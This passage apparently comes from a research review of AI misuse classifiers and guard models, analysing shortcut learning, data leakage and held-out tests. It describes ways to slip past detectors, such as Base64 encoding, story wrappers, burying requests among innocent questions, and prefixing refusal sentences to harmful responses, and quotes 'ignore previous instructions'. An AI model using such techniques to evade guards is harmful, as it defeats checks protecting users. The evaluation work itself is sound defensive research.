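The tree could imitate the classifier using only three bytes, but the classifier didn't depend on them. When the team then changed those bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic, the classifier's F1 stayed at 0.955 because it could use other bytes instead. When they altered the first 128 bytes, F1 fell to 0.398 and the classifier did about as well as chance.

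Jacobs and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on CICIDS2017 to recognise attacks that exploit Heartbleed, a bug that lets outsiders read parts of a server's memory. The test split had as few as three Heartbleed samples, and the classifier got them all right. In the original recordings, the attacker kept the connection open between messages. The team generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server leaked data, and the classifier missed all of them. The tree's main rule, based on packet size, would probably have caught them, since the packets were about as large as before. The classifier must therefore have relied on other features too, probably timing.

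Their third case, nPrintML, used 4,480 features, each a single bit from a packet header, and had an F1 of 0.999 on CICIDS2017. Trustee showed that it relied on the time to live (TTL) field, which limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. Operating systems start TTL at different values, and each device along the way lowers it. In the dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, so TTL indicated where a packet came from.

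The team repeatedly removed the most important features and retrained the model. It still reached an F1 of 0.990 when only bits from one optional part of the header remained, a score that could have been mistaken for evidence of real signal. The team also collected about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus and tested the original model on roughly equal numbers of benign flows, DoS attempts and port scans (attempts to find open services on a machine). Its average F1 was 0.282, and it identified none of the 1,344 DoS attempts. The labels came from another detection system's alerts, so some may be wrong, but label errors are unlikely to explain why the model missed every DoS attempt.

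The model recognised 14% of the port scans. Most scans in its training data were a single packet, so it could identify them by the lack of a second one. On the campus network, however, most scanners sent a second packet to avoid triggering a defence.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a similar sequence with data that researchers could collect again. After they dealt with a TTL shortcut, the new models relied on another, based on a setting for how much data a machine can receive at once. When the researchers changed their data collection again and retrained, the resulting models appeared free of shortcuts, but the paper acknowledges that some might remain.

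### Packets of one connection on both sides of a split

Much recent work tries to identify websites or apps from encrypted traffic. Encryption hides a packet's content but leaves parts of its header readable. Some of the classifiers have designs based on language models and are pretrained on unlabelled packets before being trained to classify traffic. Published accuracies reach 98%.

If researchers split the data packet by packet, some packets from a connection go into the training set and others into the test set. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain how a classifier can exploit this. Each TCP connection begins with a pseudorandom sequence number, which increases as data is sent. Suppose a visit to a news site starts at 3,141,500,000 and transfers 80,000 bytes. All its sequence numbers in that direction begin with the digits 31415. A classifier trained on half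 the packets can label the rest by matching those digits, without learning anything about news sites. On the next visit, the sequence number starts somewhere else, so those digits no longer identify the site. Packet identifiers and checksums can link packets in the same way.

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) re-tested these models in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*. Four of the eight earlier models they reviewed had used packet-by-packet splits. When the researchers kept all packets of a flow on the same side of the split, accuracy at telling 120 websites apart barely reached 40%. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so some useful information remained.

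They also tested how much the pretraining contributed. Earlier researchers had trained the entire model to classify traffic using hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which could overwrite what it had learned in pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues froze the pretrained part and trained only a classifier on top, accuracy fell below 30%. Their own model, Pcap-Encoder, did better because they had designed it to read packet headers and ignore the encrypted content, but a simple baseline matched or beat it.

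Splitting by flow doesn't remove every leak. At the start of many connections, the user's computer sends the website's name unencrypted. Dataset builders often use this name to label the traffic, so a classifier that receives it can get the label directly from the name. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that many studies include enough of the start of the connection to contain the name, often without hiding it.

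They also found that much of the supposedly encrypted traffic wasn't encrypted. In ISCXVPN2016, the dataset behind the VPN classifier that Jacobs and colleagues examined, they counted 98.9% of sessions as unencrypted. Their check looked for standard encryption protocols, so it may have missed sessions encrypted in other ways. Newer work has begun to account for these criticisms. *ProtoTab* (2026) cites reassessments in which controls for leakage cut the accuracy of representative models by more than 20 percentage points, and its own experiments split the data by flow.

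For misuse classifiers, the equivalent of a flow could be a conversation, an account or a jailbreak template. If a dataset contains 50 harmful requests that use the same role-play template, a random split will almost certainly put copies of the template in both the training and test sets.

### Five diagnostics

These experiments supply five checks that researchers can adapt to misuse classifiers:

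1. Compare with a simple baseline. This could be a model that counts words, or a rule based on one feature such as prompt length.
2. Match the sources. Take harmful and benign prompts from the same forum or chatbot log, then compare the result with a test on mixed sources.
3. Split by time. Train on prompts from before a certain date and test on later ones, with harmful and benign prompts from the same periods. Related items, such as messages from one conversation, should stay together.
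4. Explain the features. An explanation can suggest what to investigate. In a tutorial in *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods for security, one such method showed that a botnet detector relied heavily on port numbers and the time at which traffic began. The VPN case shows why researchers should then change the feature and see whether the verdict changes.
5. Remove the artefact and retrain. Testing the old classifier without the artefact measures its reliance on it, and retraining shows whether other cues can replace it. Newly collected data can help reveal whether those cues are also artefacts.

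Removing an artefact is harder in text than in network traffic. Researchers can delete a packet's TTL value without changing whether the packet belongs to an attack. If they delete "ignore previous instructions" from a prompt injection, they may also delete the attack, and "benign" may become the correct label.

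## Tests of misuse classifiers on datasets they have not seen

Fomin tested activation probes on one held-out dataset at a time to measure how far scores fall on unseen data. Other researchers have tested finished guard models on newly written prompts.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The benign prompts include Enron emails and instructions for chatbots. Merging two password datasets left 17 datasets, only six of which contain both malicious and benign prompts.

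The main probe is similar to the simple design described earlier, but it uses only the last token of the user's message instead of averaging over all tokens. Fomin trained such probes on four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Ordinary cross-validation, here with five parts, splits the prompts at random, so every dataset ends up on both sides of the split. For the held-out-dataset test, call the datasets D₁ to Dₖ, and let f₋ᵢ be a classifier trained on all of them except Dᵢ. The result for dataset i is

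LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where M is a measure such as accuracy. Seventeen datasets require 17 classifiers. On a wholly malicious dataset, accuracy is the same as recall, and on a wholly benign one it is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Neither kind has an AUC of its own, because AUC compares misuse cases with benign ones. Fomin therefore put the held-out scores from all 17 classifiers into one list and calculated a pooled AUC.

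| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the AUCs for the smallest model imply 16.9. The four probes perform similarly in cross-validation but differ clearly on the held-out test.

Six of the datasets come with an official test split, so one can compare a probe that has trained on the same source with one that has not. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

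| Dataset | Share malicious | Same source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gaps between the two accuracy columns run from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The columns use different prompts from each dataset, so the smallest gaps may mean little. In the Enron row, a probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8% of the emails as malicious, while a probe trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%.

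Results on a given dataset also vary between models. When InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Larger models don't always do better, since a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7%.

### Features that depend on one dataset

The classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore use the source as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it does. Datasets on different subjects are easy to tell apart, so the accuracy would be high whether or not the probe used the shortcut.

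Fomin therefore examined the weights of a probe. Activations are hard to interpret because one number can reflect several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts them into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept, such as toxic role-play.

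A probe trained on these features gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ. If the coefficient shrinks when one dataset is missing from training, the feature owed its importance to that dataset. Fomin calls the worst case the feature's retention:

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the coefficient after training without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 with all datasets in training, 1.8 without dataset A, 2.1 without B and 0.4 without C. The ratios are 0.9, 1.05 and 0.2, so its retention is 0.2, and most of its weight came from C. A negative ratio would mean the feature had switched from indicating misuse to indicating benign use.

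Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or lower. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), and 22 of 50 are on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends a good deal on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. Anyone who compared only these rates would have mistaken the six for reliable signs of an attack.

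A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a legitimate feature for detecting it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts, and six of the 14 shortcuts depend on it. These six may respond to attempts to get the password, which would be legitimate, or equally to the system prompt that Fomin attached to every Mosscap item, with the same secret password each time. Retention doesn't distinguish these cases, so "dataset-dependent" is a safer description of such features than "shortcut".

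### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by 0.1 point. If those features were responsible for the poor results on unseen datasets, removing them should have improved those results. (The paper's appendix reports a fall from 0.867 to 0.866 in the average AUC over the mixed datasets, but its discussion describes a change in pooled AUC.) Fomin concludes that other features compensate, and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The VPN classifier in the previous section behaved in much the same way when researchers altered three of its bytes. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the 14 features never mattered much.

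The mixed datasets are a better test of whether the source itself is the shortcut. Half of the jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so a classifier that used only their source would be right half the time. To reach 94.5%, the probe must have used something that separates attacks from benign prompts within that dataset, and much of it didn't help once the dataset was held out. The average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points over five of the six mixed datasets. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of it is malicious; including it raises the average to 41.1. Recognising the source therefore can't be the whole explanation. The probe may have learned one author's phrasing, or a kind of attack or labelling rule that the other datasets don't share.

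Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. Some gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the classes. Another trained the probe against a second classifier that predicted the source. None came close to closing the gap, and their effects on the overall held-out result ranged from -1.75 to +0.7 points.

The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about misuse. This overlap arises partly because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label, so anything that identifies the dataset also helps to predict the label. Results on individual datasets differed widely from the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a dataset of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

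### Pooled scores and new kinds of attack

Part of the drop in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. A pooled AUC compares scores from separately trained classifiers, which may use the scale from 0 to 1 differently. For example, one classifier might give its misuse case 0.2 and its benign case 0.01, while another gives 0.9 and 0.5. Each ranks its own pair correctly and has an AUC of 1. When the scores are pooled, the first classifier's misuse case (0.2) ranks below the second's benign case (0.5), so one of the four misuse-benign pairs is in the wrong order and the AUC falls to 0.75.

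Ordinary cross-validation largely avoids this problem because its five classifiers train on nearly the same mixture. In the held-out test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so the scales differed. For the probe that used sparse-autoencoder features, the pooled AUC was 0.838 and the average over the mixed datasets was 0.867. The two figures cover different prompts and slightly different settings, so the difference of about 3 points only roughly indicates the effect of pooling.

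Pooling can't explain all of the poor results, since the AUC on BIPIA was only 0.655 even though a single classifier produced all the scores. A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the 25-point fall on jayavibhav either, since the best threshold would have raised F1 by less than a point.

A held-out dataset may also contain kinds of attack that the remaining datasets lack. To examine this, Fomin held out whole categories. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when one of the two datasets in that category stayed in training and 44.6% when both were held out. Training on the same kind of request evidently helps. Mosscap has no real counterpart in the collection, so its result combines the effects of a new source and a new kind of attack.

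For jailbreaks and hidden injections, the same change lowered performance by about a point. A second dataset of nominally the same kind had barely helped. Results also differ widely within a category. When each dataset was held out in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, some of which come with accompanying context.

The held-out test therefore measures the combined effect of new formatting, new attacks, different labels and difficulty. It predicts performance on unfamiliar data better than cross-validation does, but it doesn't show how much of a fall is due to shortcuts. Some leakage also remains, because about 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, have exact duplicates in another dataset. Fomin expects that removing these duplicates would widen the gap.

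### Comparison with guard models and LLM judges

A probe that loses 8 points on unseen data may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with Prompt Guard 2 (a small detector of jailbreaks and injections), the guard model Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B itself as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate on the wholly benign datasets matched the other classifier's. The table gives recall.

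| Classifier | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| LLM judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
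| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The probe does much better than Llama Guard and the judge on hidden injections but worse than both on harmful requests. At the strictest setting, Prompt Guard 2 is ahead on everything except harmful requests. Its lead on hidden injections contradicts the paper's summary, which puts the probe ahead of Prompt Guard 2 there at equal false-positive rates.

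The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe was trained on 16 datasets from the same collection, some of which resemble the held-out one, while the other classifiers were tested as released. Their developers may also have used some of the public test prompts. The judge improves with a better instruction. Given three worked examples, it caught 46.0% of hidden injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at about the same rate.

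### Other unseen-dataset tests

A harsher version of the same test is to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) does this for all 12 ordered pairs of four datasets. It reports that, on average, a conventional classifier flagged 47.3% of benign prompts and missed 16.7% of attacks. The paper's own method flagged 32.6% and missed 26.1%, and neither would be usable in a chatbot with these error rates.

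Developers have begun to run held-out tests routinely. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated their own detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. Its F1 was about 0.986 in each round of cross-validation, but the mix contains so many attacks that flagging everything would give 0.844. When they held out each benchmark in turn, the detector scored far below the average on one, which they attribute to that benchmark's role-playing format.

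Some researchers instead choose a few unseen datasets, each to represent a particular change. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses one test for unfamiliar jailbreaks and two for unfamiliar injections. In one of the injection tests, the benign prompts come from the NotInject dataset and contain wording typical of attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) likewise assigns one dataset to each kind of change. This design makes a fall in the score easier to interpret, but the result depends on a handful of datasets.

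Classifiers can also perform well on new data. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that its prompt injection detector, trained only on the paper's own benchmark, performed strongly on a separate benchmark, IHEval. The detector also did well when trained on four subject areas and tested on four others, but all eight came from the paper's benchmark, so they were built the same way.

### Detectors on the market

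Companies that buy a detector usually can't retrain it with one dataset missing, so they can only test the finished product on their own prompts. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, ran this kind of test in early 2025 with a benchmark called BELLS. They started from 990 plain prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and produced more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some disguises scramble the text, for example by encoding it in Base64 or writing it backwards. Others wrap the request in a story or have another language model rewrite it repeatedly.

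They tested five specialised products and six general language models. They simply told the general models to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The table includes all five products and two of the general models.

| System | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
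| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary table has the headings of the first two columns the other way round, but its results for individual harm categories fit the order used here.)

LLM Guard detected four in five disguised harmful requests but almost no plain ones. Mariaccia and colleagues take this as evidence that such products match the surface patterns of known jailbreaks without identifying what the user wants. This criticism is only partly fair, because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect attacks, not plain harmful requests. Their failures on Base64 and similar encodings are harder to excuse, since encoding a request is itself a jailbreak technique.

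The "bitter lesson" of the title is that general capability beats specialised training, but the evidence for it has some weaknesses. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling, which may have favoured GPT-4 as a classifier. NeMo, the best of the products, was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate instruction.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, tested 33 systems and reached a different conclusion. The best guard models matched the best general models on plain harmful requests and were several times faster, but general models still did better on jailbreaks. The specialised detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 14.2% for general models. On prompt injection, however, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than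 69.2%.

### Newly written prompts

A public test set may have been in a guard model's training data, so several researchers have written their own prompts. In Young's test of ten guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The smallest fall was 6.5 points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young suggests that the guards' training data included the public benchmarks. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports the best scores on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks, which could result either from such training or from Qwen3Guard being a good classifier.

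The new set also has a larger share of harmful prompts, 135 of 145, compared with about 800 of 1,300 in the public set. This alone can produce a large gap in accuracy for a guard that flags few prompts. A guard that catches 20% of harmful prompts and passes 98% of benign ones, roughly as the better Llama Guard models did, will be 50% accurate on the public set and 25% accurate on the new one.

The different mix of harmful and harmless prompts accounts for at most about 5 of the 57 points Qwen3Guard lost. To reach 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones. With the same error rates on the new prompts, its accuracy would have been at least 86%. The rest of the drop must come from the new prompts themselves. Many of them present a harmful request as academic research or company business, and they may be harder to classify.

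The results in BELLS-O support that explanation. About 30% of its plain harmful prompts are handwritten, 40% come from public datasets and 30% were written by a language model. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of them without flagging any of the 300 benign prompts. Even if every prompt it missed was new, meaning not from a public dataset, it caught at least 91% of the new ones. These figures count Qwen3Guard's intermediate label, "controversial", as harmful. Without that label, recall was 82.3% overall and at least 70% on new prompts. Memorising public benchmarks therefore can't explain these results. However, Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, so their test provides little evidence about the professionally worded requests that Young used.

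For jailbreak detectors, the difference in detection rates between public and new prompts is larger. PIGuard caught 91.8% of a public collection of jailbreaks gathered from real users, but 53.5% of the new ones in BELLS-O. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of the public jailbreaks and about 18% of the new ones. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, caught 84% of each.

Much of PIGuard's fall comes from a change in the kinds of attack. The new set includes requests hidden in a list of innocent questions, and PIGuard caught only about 6% of these. On new prompts that use role-play, appeals to authority and similar persuasion, it caught 91.3%, about the same as on the public collection. But it also flagged 94% of the harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues had framed in the same ways. PIGuard can recognise an unfamiliar role-play prompt but can't tell whether the request inside it is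 harmful.

New prompts can also contain artefacts, especially if a language model writes them. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from Mistral scored highest by a wide margin, catching about 97% of harmful prompts. A modified Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After another model paraphrased them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts were synthetic, so the overall fall of 3 points means a fall of almost 9 points on those. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the small model had picked up traces of the modified model's writing style.

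The number of prompts can also exaggerate how varied a test is. One part of BELLS-O has 8,233 disguised harmful prompts, all built from ten requests. By the researchers' own estimate, these overlap so much that they carry about as much information as 155 independent prompts. The 836 benign prompts in that part all contain the same sentence. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found a similar problem in a public set of jailbreaks, which added different strings of odd characters to the same request. A detector could do well on that set by recognising that one request, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

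## Controlled edits that show what a classifier relies on

Fomin's results do not explain why scores fall on unseen datasets. Controlled edits give more direct evidence of what a classifier uses. A flag should disappear when researchers remove the harm from a prompt but keep the phrasing, and it should stay when they change the phrasing but keep the harm.

### Probes and phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained SVM probes on the activations of each prompt's last token in seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the harmful prompts, in both training and testing, came from one dataset and the benign prompts came from another.

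Wang and colleagues then trained probes on everyday instructions from Alpaca plus one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on other datasets. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, they caught at most 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same model was trained on 16 datasets and caught far more of both, so more varied training data seems to help.

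Much simpler classifiers also did well on the same-source test. Naive Bayes, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. An accuracy of 98% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

For the main experiment, the team asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The team then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions so that the prompts no longer followed the original phrasing. All the edited prompts are benign, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe classifies as benign. The paper's wording on this is inconsistent, but its paraphrasing results make sense only if accuracy is measured this way. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign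 data.

| Model | Harmful dataset | Original test | Harmful words replaced | Replaced, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

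Across four harmful datasets and two benign ones, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless prompts after the replacement (8% to 37% accuracy), so the remaining phrasing was enough to trigger them.

The design may exaggerate the effect, because the edited prompts seem to include versions of prompts the probe was trained on. A 20% test split of MaliciousInstruct, which has 100 prompts, would give results in steps of 5%, but the reported figures include 11%, 17% and 37%. If the probe was trained on nearly the same sentences with the label "harmful", some of its false alarms could come from memorisation.

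The recovery after paraphrasing is also hard to interpret because these probes tend to pass anything unfamiliar, including most of the harmful requests in the earlier test. They might have passed paraphrased harmful prompts just as often. Testing those prompts too would show whether the probes can detect harm without the familiar phrasing.

Individual words also affect the probes' output. XSTest is a benchmark whose safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

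### Questions and commands in WildGuard's training data

WildGuard is an open guard model trained largely on synthetic prompts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words in its training data that predict the label. They ranked each word w by its local mutual information (LMI) with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of all words in the data that are w and belong to a prompt labelled y, and p(y | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have that label. The logarithm is positive if the word occurs with the label more often than expected by chance. The first factor gives more weight to common words, which a classifier has more chances to use. Suppose half of all words are in safe prompts. If "how" makes up 1% of all words and 90% of its occurrences are in safe prompts, its LMI with "safe" is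 0.009 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.005. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words, always in a safe prompt, has an LMI of only about 0.000007, even though it predicts the label perfectly in this data.

The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words such as "Write", "Create" and "Generate" were signs of a harmful one. The safe examples were typically questions and the harmful ones commands, although either form can be safe or harmful.

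Tasawong and colleagues tested whether WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, use these words. Given meaningless lists of words, both models generally flagged harm-associated words more often than random ones. The team also added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard missed up to 135 of the altered prompts, compared with about 40 of the originals, estimated from its recall on the same benchmark. WildGuard missed up to 20, compared with an estimated 5. WildGuard therefore uses the keywords, but it still caught at least 97% of the altered prompts.

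WildGuard's results on XSTest also show that it does more than count keywords. On average, safe-associated words make up 36% of a harmful prompt in XSTest and 29% of a safe one, so a classifier that only counted keywords would mislabel many of them. WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 98.4%.

The researchers then tried to subtract the effect of the keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, and used the guard's score on the shuffled version as an estimate of their effect:

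adjusted score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here f(X) is the original score, λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and α sets how much to subtract. They did this separately for the two groups of keywords. The table gives WildGuard's averages over six benchmarks.

| Keyword effect subtracted | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Harm-associated words, α = 1 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
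| Safe-associated words, α = 1 | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Subtracting the effect of harm-associated words reduced false alarms but let more harmful prompts through, and subtracting the effect of safe-associated words did the reverse. Raising or lowering the threshold would produce the same kind of trade-off. The keywords had also helped WildGuard make correct decisions, and removing their influence gave it no better basis for them.

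### Position and trigger words in injection defences

Some developers defend against prompt injection by fine-tuning the main model to ignore injected instructions, while others put a separate classifier in front of it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, but only the separate classifier is a misuse classifier in the sense used here.

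They tested two fine-tuning methods, StruQ and SecAlign, for sensitivity to position. Each prompt contained two unrelated, harmless exam questions, and a model "refused" one if the researchers could not extract an answer to it. These are the refusal rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
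| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The StruQ defence trains a model to follow instructions in one field of the prompt and treat another field as data. On Llama, Li and colleagues put the first question in the user's field and the second in a separate input field, so a model that ignored the second question may have been behaving as StruQ's developers intended. On Mistral, both questions were in the same field, and the second was still much more likely to go unanswered. The Mistral results are therefore better evidence of a shortcut based on position.

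The paper also reports that the defended models lose accuracy on topics absent from their defence training. For Llama with SecAlign, for example, average accuracy over three exam benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 22.4%. But five of the six averages in this comparison match those from the position test, so they may not be separate evidence. The comparison also includes no topics from the defence training, so a general loss of ability after fine-tuning would look the same.

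The test of trigger words used separate classifiers and a dataset called NotInject. To build the dataset, *InjecGuard* (2024) found words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, removed unsuitable ones, and had language models write harmless sentences with the rest. There are 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and any flag is a false alarm because all the sentences are harmless.

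Li and colleagues ran five classifiers on a mix of ordinary benign prompts, on the NotInject sentences with three trigger words, and on the same sentences with those words deleted. The table shows the share of prompts flagged.

| Classifier | Ordinary benign prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
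| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's main claim is that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure appears to come from the 49-point difference between Lakera Guard's first two results, but those results come from different sets of prompts, and the second set has three trigger words per prompt. Deleting the trigger words is a cleaner test. It lowered Lakera Guard's false refusal rate by only 11 points, so something else about these sentences must have caused most of its false refusals. ProtectAI v2's rate fell by 30 points, so it depended much more on the words themselves. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most benign prompts whether or not they contained trigger words.

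Deleting words can also leave an odd sentence. As a further control, the design called for inserting a random technical term of similar length in place of a trigger word. Li and colleagues write that these terms did not increase refusals, but they give no figures.

The fine-tuned models were less sensitive to trigger words when prompted to judge whether a prompt was an injection. Llama 3 with SecAlign wrongly flagged 18 of the 113 sentences as injections, compared with 8 for Llama 3 without a defence. Mistral with SecAlign wrongly flagged none.

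Several guard models that look for harmful content do well on NotInject. On sentences with three trigger words, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 2.7% for WildGuard, 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and 10.6% for a Granite model. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard had no false positives. NotInject is an easier test for such guards because its trigger words are typical of injections, not of harmful requests. A guard can also avoid false alarms by flagging very little. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, a version of ShieldGemma had the lowest average recall of six guards, at 66.2%.

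### Refusal phrases in harmful responses

Guard models that check responses can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat a refusal as a sign that the response is safe. Developers often collect safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models that comply. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two training sets built from such responses. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, has 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

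A guard trained on this data could learn that a refusal makes a response safe, even if harmful instructions follow it. To test this, the team added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted the responses for which at least one flipped the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they repeated this with three sentences that contained no refusal, such as a fact about Paris.

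| Guard model | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
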